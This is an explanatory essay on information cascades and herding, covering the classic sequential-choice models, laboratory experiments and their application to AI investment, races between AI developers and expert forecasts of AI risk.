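# Information cascades and herding in AI investment, AI races and groups of AI agents

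## How rational people can copy one another into a mistake

In an information cascade, each person's best action does not depend on their own evidence. A cascade can arise when people decide one after another, and each can see what the earlier ones did but not what they knew. Once enough earlier choices agree, a sensible newcomer follows them regardless of her own evidence. Her choice therefore reveals nothing about that evidence, so the next person faces the same decision, and everyone may end up relying on the judgement of the first two or three people. Herding is a broader term for many people or systems ending up with the same action, whatever the cause.

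Two papers formalized the idea. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) sets out a two-choice model that much later work builds on. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) independently reaches a similar conclusion. Writers on artificial intelligence have since used the idea to explain the boom in AI investment, the race between AI developers, and the tendency of language models to shift toward agreement when they read one another's answers. Whether it fits any of these cases depends on conditions specified in the original models.

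Banerjee opens with an example in which a hundred people choose between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out believing there is a 51% chance that A is better. Each person also has private evidence, all of it equally reliable. Ninety-nine people have evidence that favours B, but the one person whose evidence favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person sees this and infers that the first person's evidence favoured A. That cancels her own evidence for B, so she falls back on the initial belief and goes to A too. She would have chosen A whatever her evidence, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and reasons the same way. All hundred eat at A, although their combined evidence makes it practically certain that B is better.

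### The two-choice model

In the model of Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, people decide one after another whether to adopt or reject something. Adopting costs 1/2 and returns 1 if it is good or 0 if it is bad. The return is the same for everybody, and the two possibilities are equally likely at the outset. A person therefore adopts whenever she puts the chance that it is good above one half. Each person has a private signal, which is a piece of evidence about whether adopting is good. The signal is right with probability p, which is above one half and the same for everyone, and errors are independent across people. Everyone sees all the earlier decisions but not the signals behind them. Anyone who is indifferent tosses a coin.

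The survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) calls the first three people Ann, Bob and Carol. Ann has only her own signal, so she follows it, and everyone after her can infer her signal from her action. Suppose she adopts. If Bob's signal is also good, he adopts too. If it is bad, it exactly offsets Ann's, and he tosses a coin to decide.

Suppose that Ann and Bob have both adopted and Carol has a bad signal. She knows that Ann's signal was good. Bob's was probably good too, but he may have had a bad one and adopted on a coin flip. The two adoptions are therefore stronger evidence than one good signal but weaker than two. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, Carol should put the chance that adopting is good at (p + 1)/3, which is above one half whenever p is. She therefore adopts whether her signal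 is good or bad, and a cascade has begun. Dan, the fourth to choose, learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did, as does everyone after him.

If Ann and Bob act differently, their signals must have been opposite. The signals cancel, so Carol is in the same position Ann was, and Dan is in Bob's. Only the difference between the number of adoptions and the number of rejections matters, and a cascade starts when one leads the other by two.

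If p = 0.7, Ann and Bob hold different signals with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. Bob then flips a coin, and half the time he chooses the opposite of Ann. So the chance of no cascade after two people is p(1 − p) = 0.21, and the chance that one has started is 79%. The chance of no cascade after ten people, or five pairs, is 0.21⁵, about one in 2,500.

Is the cascade the right one? Suppose that adopting is in fact good. Ann and Bob both adopt with probability p(p + 1)/2, which is 0.595, and both reject with probability (1 − p)(2 − p)/2, which is 0.195. In the remaining cases the process begins again from scratch, so only the ratio counts, and the chance of ending in the correct cascade is

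p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

or 0.595/0.79, about 75%. One person acting alone on a single signal is right 70% of the time. If people could see each other's signals instead of only their actions, those far down the line would be right almost always. A crowd of any size thus gains five percentage points out of a possible thirty. Bikhchandani and colleagues show in the survey that the share of the possible gain stays below one half however accurate the signals are, and falls towards nothing when they are poor.

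### Order, news and expert first movers

The same evidence in a different order can give the opposite result. If the first four signals are good, good, bad, bad, everyone in the line adopts, but if the order is reversed, everyone rejects. This path dependence is a reason to be wary of grand explanations for a mass movement whose direction may have depended on who happened to decide early.

Once a cascade has started, further adoptions carry no information. With p = 0.7, an onlooker who has seen Ann and Bob adopt should put the chance that adopting is good at 75%, and the figure is still 75% after two thousand adoptions. One contrary piece of public news, only as accurate as a single private signal, cuts it to 57%, and the next person with a bad signal will then reject. In their 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that even news slightly weaker than one private signal is enough to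 do this. They also calculated how much occasional news helps. With p = 0.75 and no news, the correct cascade forms 81% of the time. If an average of one extra signal per thousand people becomes public, the thousandth person finds the correct cascade running 86% of the time. With ten per thousand, this rises to 98%.

Even a suspicion that circumstances have changed can be enough to reverse a cascade. In an example from the same model, there is a one-in-ten chance that the right choice is redrawn at random after the hundredth person, and so a 5% chance that it changes. The next person goes back to using her own signal, and the common behaviour ends up reversed a little over 9% of the time, nearly twice as often as the right choice changes.

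Surprisingly, a group can do worse when the first person to decide is slightly better informed than the rest. Suppose Ann's signal is right 71% of the time and everyone else's is right 70% of the time. If Bob's signal contradicts Ann's choice, he no longer flips a coin but follows her, and so does everyone after him. Their choices then depend only on Ann's signal and are right 71% of the time, compared with the 75% they would have reached with equally accurate signals. People from the third onwards would do better if Ann were slightly worse informed than the rest, because Bob would then act on his own signal and reveal it. A public announcement made before anyone decides has the same harmful effect if it is only a little more accurate than a private signal, but a very accurate one helps everybody. The survey mentions an old remedy used in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, where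 judges voted in order of seniority with the most junior first. U.S. Navy courts keep a similar order.

### What a cascade needs

The most obvious requirement for a cascade is that people can't see the reasons behind one another's choices. If Carol could see Bob's signal, or if he could tell her what it was and she trusted him, evidence would keep accumulating and the people in line would eventually settle on the truth.

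Cascades also require coarse actions. A person who is 57% sure and a person who is 99% sure both adopt, and observers cannot tell them apart. If each could instead choose an amount, and the payoff fell smoothly with distance from the best amount, their choices would show how strongly they believed, and later people could work out their signals. Adding a few options does not always help. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues gives an example with p = 0.7, where the penalty is the square of a person's distance from the true value, which is 0 or 1. With a third option at the midpoint, the first person picks it whatever her signal, because her average penalty is 0.25 there and 0.30 if she follows her signal. Everyone after her does the same, so no signals are ever revealed. With five evenly spaced options, the typical error falls from 0.5 to below 0.2. For very weak signals, with p = 0.51,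 even 49 options do no better than three.

Banerjee's main model shows that people can herd even with a continuous range of choices, when near misses earn nothing. The options are all the points on a line, only one of them earns a return, and nobody knows in advance which. Some people get a tip naming a point. A tip is either right or pure noise, and its holder cannot tell which. There is no point in moving a little way from a predecessor's choice towards one's own tip, so people either copy exactly or go their own way. Once the first tip-holder has a follower, the next person follows as well unless her tip matches a point that somebody has already chosen. If half the people have tips and half the tips are right, his formula gives a one-in-three chance that nobody ever finds the right point, however many people choose. If the same people chose without watching each other, about a quarter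 of them would find it. Banerjee calls the harm that each follower does to those who choose later the herd externality, and he shows that a large population can gain if the first few people have to choose without seeing one another's choices.

The third condition concerns the strength of private evidence. A 70% signal can shift the odds by a factor of only 7 to 3, so once the odds that people infer from earlier actions are longer than that, no signal can overturn them. Smith and Sørensen generalised this point in 2000, in a result that the survey sets out. They call signals bounded if there is a limit to how sure any one signal can make its holder, and unbounded if some signals can bring their holder arbitrarily close to certainty. People are sure to learn the truth in the long run if and only if signals are unbounded. If signals are bounded but can take infinitely many values, a cascade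 may never fully form, because each person keeps some chance of breaking away. But that chance shrinks so fast that the crowd can still settle on the wrong action for good.

The distinction between bounded and unbounded signals matters less in practice than in theory. No one can tell from data whether overwhelming evidence is extremely rare or nonexistent, and learning from unbounded signals may be too slow to notice. If people must pay even a little for private signals, they eventually stop buying them, and new evidence stops arriving whether signals are bounded or not.

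Herding also depends on payoffs. In the basic model, other people's choices don't affect a person's payoff. Banerjee considers a prize for being the first to choose correctly, as in academic research or patents, and finds that a modest prize leaves much of the herding in place, while a very large one can eliminate it. A price that rises as people buy also changes how much a follower can gain.

Usually, not everyone sees every earlier choice. The results of the 1992 model still hold if people see only the last few actions or a running total, but a restricted view can also make imitation beneficial. *Informative Imitation* (Antić and Pei, 2026) studies people who see how many of the last few people adopted a risky option, but don't know when the process began. Some know whether the option is profitable, some find it cheap enough to adopt regardless, and the rest must guess. Someone who sees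 three adoptions in a row cannot tell whether those three are the whole run or the last of thirty. When the uninformed imitate more readily, runs grow longer and include more choices by people who knew, which makes the herd better evidence of whether the option is profitable. The effect can reverse if people hear of the option only from one another, most find it cheap and few are informed.

### Tests in the laboratory

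Outside a laboratory, it is hard to show that people ignored their private evidence, because researchers cannot see that evidence. Anderson and Holt (1997) solved this problem in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* by supplying the evidence themselves. In the simplest version of their game, one urn holds two balls marked a and one marked b, and another urn holds the reverse. The experimenter secretly picks an urn. Students take turns drawing a ball from it in private and publicly guessing which urn it is, and those who guess correctly earn money. Each ball is a signal that is correct with probability p = 2/3. Rational cascades formed in most rounds where the early draws made them possible.

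Alevy, Haigh and List (2006), in *Information Cascades*, tested whether professional traders behave differently from students. They ran a closely related game with 55 traders from the floor of the Chicago Board of Trade and 54 undergraduates, in groups of five or six over 15 rounds. Each round was worth $4 to a trader and $1 to a student. In 441 of the 1,647 decisions, a player following the theory would have gone against their own ball. Players did so in 245 of these cases, or 56%. The rate was 61% for students and 49% for traders, but the difference was not statistically significant. The traders also did not earn significantly less.

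The reason is that earlier players make mistakes. In theory, a player who sees two matching guesses and then draws a ball that points to the other urn should give the crowd's urn a 67% chance of being right. After allowing for the errors earlier players actually made, Alevy and colleagues put that chance at 59% among students and 51% among traders. A trader who went with his own ball was therefore almost as likely to be right as one who followed the crowd. In a harder version, where one kind of ball carried much less information than the other, 25 of the 99 cascades that students joined were wrong, compared with 8 of 66 for traders. Traders, unlike students, were more willing to follow earlier players who had a record of sound decisions.

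*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 experiments to measure how often people should have followed others, given how those others actually played. A player who wants to maximise earnings should abandon her own signal as soon as the odds against it pass 1:1. The average player did so only when the odds passed 2:1, and most players failed to follow others when doing so would have earned them more.

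*Do We Follow Others when We Should?* (Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel, 2012) corrected that finding. Weizsäcker had estimated the accuracy of the signals from the draws that happened to occur, although the players had been told the true figures. Using the true figures, and 30,683 decisions from a largely overlapping set of experiments, the paper found a smaller bias. When players should have followed others, they did so 60% of the time, rather than the 44% Weizsäcker had reported, and still earned 87% of what perfect choices would have earned them. They switched to following others at odds of about 1.6 to 1. When their own signal was the better guide, they followed it 92% of the time.

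So people do join cascades, but they rely on their own evidence more than perfect reasoners in the theory would. This makes their own choices slightly worse but helps those who come later, who can infer a person's signal from an action that depends on it. Even if everyone in the two-choice model used their own signal only to break ties, instead of flipping a coin, the correct cascade would form 84% of the time at p = 0.7, up from 75%. The players also knew how good everyone's evidence was and that each draw was independent, advantages that people rarely have elsewhere.

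### Other causes of the same agreement

In the field an observer usually sees only that people agree. Fragility offers one clue to the cause. In the 1992 paper Bikhchandani and colleagues note that conformity which rests on punishment or on the advantages of joining in grows more robust as numbers grow, whereas a cascade with a million followers is no sturdier than one with three. At least five other causes can produce agreement that looks like a cascade from outside:

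- Common evidence. People who have all read the same convincing test result will choose alike without watching each other.
- Payoff externalities, where one party's action changes what another gains from acting. A video format is worth more when others use it, and a rival's investment may make it costlier to stay out.
- Reputation. A manager may copy other managers because being wrong alone does more harm to a career than being wrong in company.
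- Social pressure, under which people conform to avoid sanctions, or profess in public a view that they do not hold.
- A shared source. If a hundred people consult the same adviser or the same algorithm, their agreement amounts to one opinion counted a hundred times.

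## AI investment and the race between developers

Most of the money going into AI infrastructure comes from five American companies: Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts their combined capital spending at $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025, and gives a forecast of about $755 billion for 2026. The 2026 figure is 2.4% of US GDP, compared with a peak of about 1.5% for telecommunications investment in the late 1990s. The totals include some warehouses and offices, but the five companies spent about $150 billion a year before the boom, so AI accounts for most of the rise. Spending has since run ahead of the forecast, which included $690 billion for the four companies other than Oracle. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that those four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter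 of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year.

These companies watch one another closely, but they don't fit the two-choice model well. Cascades are more likely when there are few options and the reasons for each choice stay hidden. Each company can raise its spending by a little or a lot, and it publishes that spending every quarter and explains it to shareholders, so rivals learn something about how strongly it believes in AI and why.

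### Funding rounds and share prices

Private funding rounds come closest to those conditions. An investor offered a place in a round usually has to accept the terms or decline. She can see which funds have already agreed to invest, but not what they found when they examined the company. If her own examination leaves her doubtful but two respected funds have joined, she may reasonably conclude that they know something she doesn't, even though the second may have joined only because of the first. She mostly can't see which investors turned the company down, so if she is incautious she will consider only the favourable decisions.

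Some data are consistent with a cascade among investors. PitchBook's *Q4 2025 Emerging Tech Indicator* tracks early-stage deals in AI and other new technologies that involve the 15 top venture capital firms. These deals totaled a record $33.1 billion in 2025, although there were fewer of them than usual, and startups with a top backer raised much more money at much higher valuations than others did. The same pattern would appear if top firms simply picked better companies, or if a famous backer made a company more valuable by helping it hire staff and win customers.

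High valuations also limit how far a cascade can go, because earlier investors' optimism raises the price that later ones pay. The effect is clearest in a stock market. Suppose a share will turn out to be worth either $1 or nothing, with equal chances, and each trader has a private signal that is right 70% of the time. After each trade, the price moves to the share's expected value given the trades so far, whereas the cost in the two-choice model stays at 50 cents.

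Ann has a good signal and buys, and the price rises to 70 cents. If Bob's signal is bad, it cancels hers, so he values the share at 50 cents and sells. If his signal is good, he values it at 84 cents and buys, which raises the price to 84 cents. If Carol then has a bad signal, she values the share at 70 cents and sells. If the share always cost 50 cents, she would buy whatever her signal. Because the price moves, all three act on their own signals, and the price reflects the evidence from each trade.

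*Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Avery and Zemsky, 1998) proved that price adjustment prevents herding when traders are uncertain only about an event's effect on a share's value. If they are also unsure whether the event has happened, they may herd, but this need not distort prices, because prices are set with allowance for how little herding trades reveal. Serious mispricing, usually short-lived, becomes possible when traders also don't know how well informed the others are. A later review, *Informational Cascades in Financial Economics* (Romano), likewise concludes that cascades are rare where prices adjust continuously, with similar exceptions.

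AI shares may well be among the exceptions, since it is hard to tell whether a surge of buying comes from people who understand the technology. Even so, a cascade is less likely to last in listed shares than in private rounds. Everyone in a private round typically pays the same price, and the next round may be a year away. People who think a private company is overvalued can rarely bet against it, so their doubts don't lower the price.

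Professional investors may also herd to protect their careers. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers may copy one another and ignore solid private information because they worry about how the job market will judge their ability. Lecture slides by Moreno de Barreda (2011), *Reputational Herding*, explain the key assumption that able managers all see the same truth while poor ones see unrelated noise, which makes agreement a sign of ability.

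Suppose half of all managers are able and all get the same signal, while the rest get random signals. If everyone acted on their own signal, an employer should raise the estimated chance that each of two managers is able from 50% to 60% if they agreed, and lower it to 33% if they disagreed. The second manager therefore has a reason to copy the first regardless of her own signal. If the investment then fails, the two share the blame, because able managers could also have been misled by something unforeseeable.

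A manager who herds to protect her reputation, unlike someone in a cascade, may privately think the crowd is wrong. Shared information also affects the two kinds of herding differently. An investor who has read the same test results and talked to the same chip suppliers as an earlier investor learns little from the earlier one's choice, so she has less reason to defer to it. But *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, a study of stock analysts, argues that shared information makes reputational herding more likely. Its model also predicts that people with strong reputations herd less, because they trust their own judgement more and can survive a mistake. AI investors share much of their information, so reputation is at least as plausible a cause of their herding as inference from others' choices.

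### Experiments on copying

Two experiments tested whether ordinary companies adopt AI because others do. The larger one was part of a European Central Bank survey in late 2025. For *Innovation without borders*, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues asked senior managers at 3,316 firms in twelve countries to guess what share of similar firms had invested in AI. They then told a random half of the firms the true figures for their own country and for Germany, France and Italy combined.

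Most firms underestimated the share of firms in their own country investing in AI. On average, firms guessed about 16%, some 14 percentage points too low. Firms that learned the true figures planned to devote 10.13% of their investment over the next year to AI, compared with 8.33% for the others. A firm raises the AI share of its planned investment by an estimated 0.57 percentage points for each additional percentage point of domestic peers it expects to invest in AI. Beliefs about foreign firms had no detectable effect.

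A firm might respond this way because its peers' choices suggest that AI is profitable, which is the kind of inference that drives a cascade, or because it fears losing customers to them. The lack of response to foreign firms suggests that competition is the reason. If managers were mainly learning whether the technology works, a Portuguese firm should also respond to adoption in Germany, although what works there may not work in a different business environment. The effect also looked stronger in less concentrated markets, where more firms compete (0.80 points against 0.42), but the estimates for these subgroups are uncertain.

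The second experiment gives less support to either explanation. *The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on about 3,000 Italian firms in a Bank of Italy survey. Firms again underestimated their competitors' adoption, by almost 25 points. Telling them the true figure raised the share that planned to adopt robots by 6.7 points but had no detectable effect on plans to adopt AI, though the study was too small to rule out a modest one. The researchers suggest that many firms were already using AI, or were only trying it out, and so reacted cautiously to news about others. The effects appeared slightly larger in more concentrated markets, the reverse of the European pattern. That difference was not statistically significant either, so the two studies don't settle how much of the effect comes from learning and how much from competition.

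Both studies measured firms' plans, and neither could show what private evidence a firm had set aside. Still, the European firms don't appear to have been in a cascade. When they revised their beliefs, they gave about one-third of the weight to the new figures and two-thirds to their own earlier estimate. Most firms also underestimated how many of their peers were investing, so overestimating the number can't explain why so many had already invested. The companies building data centres, by contrast, know what their rivals spend.

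### A race without a mistake

Rivalry can lead firms to spend too much even when none of them misjudges anything. Suppose five firms compete for a prize of $100 billion, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Each firm does best by spending $16 billion if the others do the same. It then has a 20% chance of winning and an expected gain of $4 billion after subtracting what it spent. Together the firms spend $80 billion, although one of them would still win the prize if they all spent less.

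*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper published by the Bank for International Settlements, applies this logic to AI. In its model, a few firms end up with most of the market, and each invests partly to take business from the others. Unlike in the simple contest, the spending also creates something useful, so the efficient amount is well above zero. With figures from company accounts and disclosed deals, the model implies that firms invest about 50% more than is efficient. If demand for AI responds less to lower prices, it implies that they invest around three times the efficient amount.

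Firms in the model also borrow and buy stakes in one another so that they can commit early. This makes a crash more likely, and larger booms lead to deeper crashes. The size of these effects depends on the assumption that a few firms will dominate. If customers can easily switch suppliers, winning is worth less, and rivalry explains less of the spending.

The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) gives the same motive as a partial explanation of the boom and describes how scarcity may add to it. Electricity, advanced chips and grid equipment are in short supply, so firms sign long contracts to secure future capacity. A company that expects chips to run out has a reason to order sooner, which makes them scarcer for everyone else, whereas in the stock-market example a rising price gave Carol a reason to sell. The BIS compares the boom with the canal mania of the 1830s, the British railway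 mania of the 1840s, the electrification boom of the 1920s and the dotcom boom of the 1990s. Each began with a real breakthrough and drew in more capital than its commercial returns could justify.

Wachter and Wachter take a more favourable view, treating the spending as evidence of what managers expect AI to achieve. A firm that maximises its value keeps investing until the last dollar only just pays for itself, so the amount it invests reveals how productive it expects the investment to be. The five companies spent about $155 billion in 2022. If a quarter of their equipment wears out each year, that spending would sustain a stock of $620 billion. Wachter and Wachter expect the companies to spend $2,452 billion between 2024 and 2027, including their own estimate for the final year. After allowing for wear, they calculate that spending on this scale makes sense only if productivity in AI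 has risen by a factor of

(2,452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7

They acknowledge that the estimate reflects what managers believe, which may not be true, and that a bubble or a winner-take-all race could inflate it. To test the effect of such a race, they repeat the calculation as though each company expected to be the only survivor. The implied increase then ranges from a factor of 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. Belief in a large gain therefore seems to explain part of the investment, even if rivalry does too.

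The calculation can't show how the companies formed their belief. If the five companies reached their views separately, their spending reflects five independent judgements that AI will be profitable. If four of them raised their forecasts because the first was spending heavily, it is closer to one judgement counted five times. The inferred factor of 2.7 would be the same in both cases, but an outsider should trust it far less in the second.

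### Laboratories and governments

AI developers often copy one another's methods, and with good reason. In September 2024 the American company OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Other developers released similar models within months. Unlike people in a cascade, they could see o1's results on published tests and run their own tests. Any cascade in AI research is more likely to involve methods that hardly anyone tries. Laboratories seldom publish their failures, so outsiders can't easily tell whether others have tested and rejected an unfashionable method or never tried it.

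Matching a rival's pace differs from an information cascade because a developer may do it without learning anything from the rival. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. In the model, once the market passes a critical size, firms keep racing even though the risk of catastrophe means they would expect to be worse off if they achieved AGI. This can happen even when every firm judges the danger correctly, because one firm dropping out doesn't stop the others.

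Better information can make a race more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses how much safety work to do. Safety work slows a team down, but disaster is more likely if the winner has done less of it. In one case, there are two teams, and each considers its rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Their capabilities can differ by at most the lead a team would gain by skipping all safety work. If neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, each does half of the possible safety work, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

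If each team knows the other's capability as well as its own, the leader can do only as much safety work as its lead allows. If it did more, the other team could cut its own safety work and win. The lead averages a third of the possible range, so the chance of disaster rises to 67%. A leader far enough ahead could still take every precaution, so knowing about rivals doesn't always do harm. Sharing private evidence is a standard cure for a cascade, but telling developers exactly how close their rivals are could make a race worse.

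Governments can have the same two motives. A state that sees a rival spend heavily on military AI might infer that the rival's experts know something important, or it might fear ending up weaker. If it discovered that the rival was only guessing, the inference would lose force, but the fear would remain for as long as the rival kept spending.

Public appeals by the leaders of AI companies in 2026 suggest that they feel caught in a race. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown. "AI leaders beg" (Axios, December 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026) proposes legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. A developer that keeps up only because falling behind would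 hurt it has a reason to want everyone held back, whereas one that had inferred from its rivals' speed that speed was wise would not. The request could also be self-serving, since rules may burden smaller competitors more. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture".

### DeepSeek and the bubble debate

Cascades are fragile, so contrary news should be able to stop one. Such news reached AI investors in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American ones and had apparently cost far less to train. If good AI needed fewer chips than expected, much of the planned spending looked unnecessary. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost 17% of its market value, or nearly $600 billion.

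The five companies still invested 69% more in 2025 than in 2024, and then planned to roughly double that in 2026. In a cascade, a public shock of this size should have made at least some of them hesitate. Nvidia's shares also recovered, and passed their earlier peak by the end of June.

This is evidence against a simple cascade among the big spenders, but it isn't decisive, because the news was ambiguous. Cheaper AI might attract so many more users that demand for chips would rise. The news also showed that a new competitor had nearly caught up, which in a race is a reason to spend more. The fall in Nvidia's share price doesn't show that a cascade had broken in the stock market either, because prices also drop sharply when well-informed traders get bad news.

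The debate over whether AI is a bubble doesn't settle the matter either. Economists usually define a bubble as the part of a price that expected future profits can't justify. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (Wang and Chen, 2026) reviews the main ways of looking for one. Analysts can compare a price with estimates of future cash flow, test whether it has grown explosively, measure enthusiasm in news and share issues, or estimate how long capital spending will take to pay for itself. The paper concluded in May 2026 that AI was a real technological revolution with bubble-like pricing in some areas, such as private model developers and speculative data centres. The largest listed suppliers had substantial revenue behind their valuations.

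Credit markets provide another indicator. In January, a BIS bulletin (2026) noted that share prices reflected far more optimism about AI companies than the pricing of their debt did. By June, according to the BIS annual report, the cost of insuring some of that debt had begun to rise, while share prices were still based on expectations of large gains. This gap can arise even if lenders and shareholders agree about the future. If AI succeeds spectacularly, shareholders collect the profits while lenders are only repaid, so lenders pay more attention to the chance of failure.

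All these indicators concern prices, debts and returns, whereas a cascade depends on whether people set aside their own evidence. If a cascade led investors in AI to the right action, there might be no overpricing to detect. A bubble can also grow without a cascade if buyers know that a share is overpriced but expect to sell it to someone else for more. A venture fund could look for a cascade by having its partners score each company before and after they hear who else is investing.

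## Shared beliefs about AI among experts, the public and chatbot users

Few people can judge for themselves when advanced AI will arrive or how dangerous it will be, so most rely on others. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, wrote that many people who follow the subject closely quote a "timeline", a forecast of when AI will reach some high level of ability, but few have worked one out themselves. Clarke suspected that their knowledge all came from about ten people, and that everyone was mistaking repetition of those ten people's views for new evidence. The post appeared on an online forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has drawn many people into work on AI risk.

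### Counting one person's evidence twice

Suppose Ruth, Omar and Tess each start out thinking there is a 50% chance that AI will match people at most work by 2040. Ruth finds evidence that puts the odds at 3 to 1 in favour, so she reports 75%. Omar finds separate evidence that puts the odds at 2 to 1 against. On that alone he would say 33%. But he has heard Ruth's figure and trusts it, so he combines it with his own evidence, gets odds of 3 to 2 in favour, and tells Tess 60%.

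Tess has no evidence of her own. If she treats Ruth's 75% and Omar's 60% as separate findings, she multiplies odds of 3 by odds of 1.5 and gets 4.5 to 1, or 82%. Omar's evidence against early arrival has then made her more confident of it, because she has counted Ruth's evidence twice. The correct figure is Omar's 60%, which already includes Ruth's evidence.

Omar could prevent the mistake by giving Tess both his numbers. Forum users call the 33% his independent impression, or what he would believe if he ignored the mere fact that other people believe something. He can still act on the 60%, his best estimate all things considered.

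Tess's double counting differs slightly from an information cascade, in which people correctly account for who observed whom. She could correct her error by asking Omar whom he had listened to. Such errors are harder to correct once beliefs turn into yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to leave a job to work on AI safety.

*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reported a survey that asked 91 forum users whose views on AI timelines they relied on. Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a widely read 2020 forecast, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Four other well-known writers on AI risk came next. Two of those four based their views on assumptions similar to Cotra's, so the list overstates the number of separate opinions. The respondents were volunteers, and some may have named themselves because they didn't want to admit that they had adopted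 someone else's view.

There are good reasons to defer to other people's views. Nobody has time to study everything, and a view may be right even if the person who adopted it can't explain it. In a comment on Clarke's first post, Evan Gaensbauer recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people told him AI would soon pass a certain milestone. They had heard this from clever people they trusted, and the claim originated with Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. Together they represented roughly one independent opinion, but AI did pass the milestone about a year later.

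The main argument against deference is that someone who adopts an estimate without knowing the reasoning behind it can't tell which news should change it. Choosing whom to trust also takes judgement, because the experts disagree. Another commenter pointed out that experts may have chosen their field because they already held its central belief. About 70% of philosophers of religion lean towards theism, for example, compared with 16% of philosophers in general. Likewise, people who already fear AI may be the ones who become experts on its risks, which could explain their agreement even if they didn't copy each other. Rejecting the crowd doesn't guarantee independence either. Geoffrey Miller warned in the same discussion of "anti-deference", where a group treats a disliked critic's doubts as a reason to believe the opposite.

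### The persuasion tournament

If people readily defer to one another about AI, months of exposure to opposing views should bring their views closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers a test of this. From June to October 2022, 80 experts on various threats to humanity and 89 "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records on short-range predictions, took part in four stages of forecasting and debate. They worked in teams, explained their reasoning in writing and revised their estimates, and the organisers paid bonuses for persuasive arguments. Since nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, the organisers scored long-range answers partly by how well each person predicted other participants' answers.

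AI experts and superforecasters ended far apart. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction, or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, according to figures the Forecasting Research Institute published with Rose Hadshar. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. "Few minds were changed", even among the most active participants, according to the Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023).

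Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, especially on questions whose answers were too far off to prove them wrong soon. Those most worried about AI also overestimated how worried others were. Some participants offered another explanation, that slow written exchanges with anonymous teammates were a poor way to argue. According to a reader of the full report, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

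In a second project, the Institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI, and each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the Institute's research director said the worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. By the end, the two groups understood each other's arguments but had hardly changed their estimates. Learning the answer to even the most informative question they could find about events before 2030 would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. Yet both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics also gave a 30% chance of extinction or some other very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand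 years, close to the worried group's 40%.

The experts and superforecasters did not defer to one another, much like the laboratory players who trusted their own signals more than they should have. This is evidence against a cascade between the two groups, but each group could have herded before the tournament began. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The superforecasters are a small social group too, and Hadshar notes that they have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. To test for herding within a group, researchers would need to know what its members thought before they met one another.

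By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts an 8.6% chance. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

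The experts did better on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions. A person's short-range accuracy also had no clear relation to their view of long-range risk, so we can't yet tell from these results which camp to believe about 2100. The results do support deferring to the median of everyone's forecasts, which was much more accurate than a typical individual's. That benefit would shrink if participants copied one another.

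### New evidence or copied opinion

Both groups underestimated AI, although neither had persuaded the other. Without influencing each other, people can make the same mistake by extrapolating from the same history and correct it when they see the same news.

Something like this may explain a large shift in AI researchers' forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences and journals. In late 2023, their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the date at 2060. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, which anyone could try, so even researchers who had never discussed timelines with a colleague had good reason to bring their forecasts forward.

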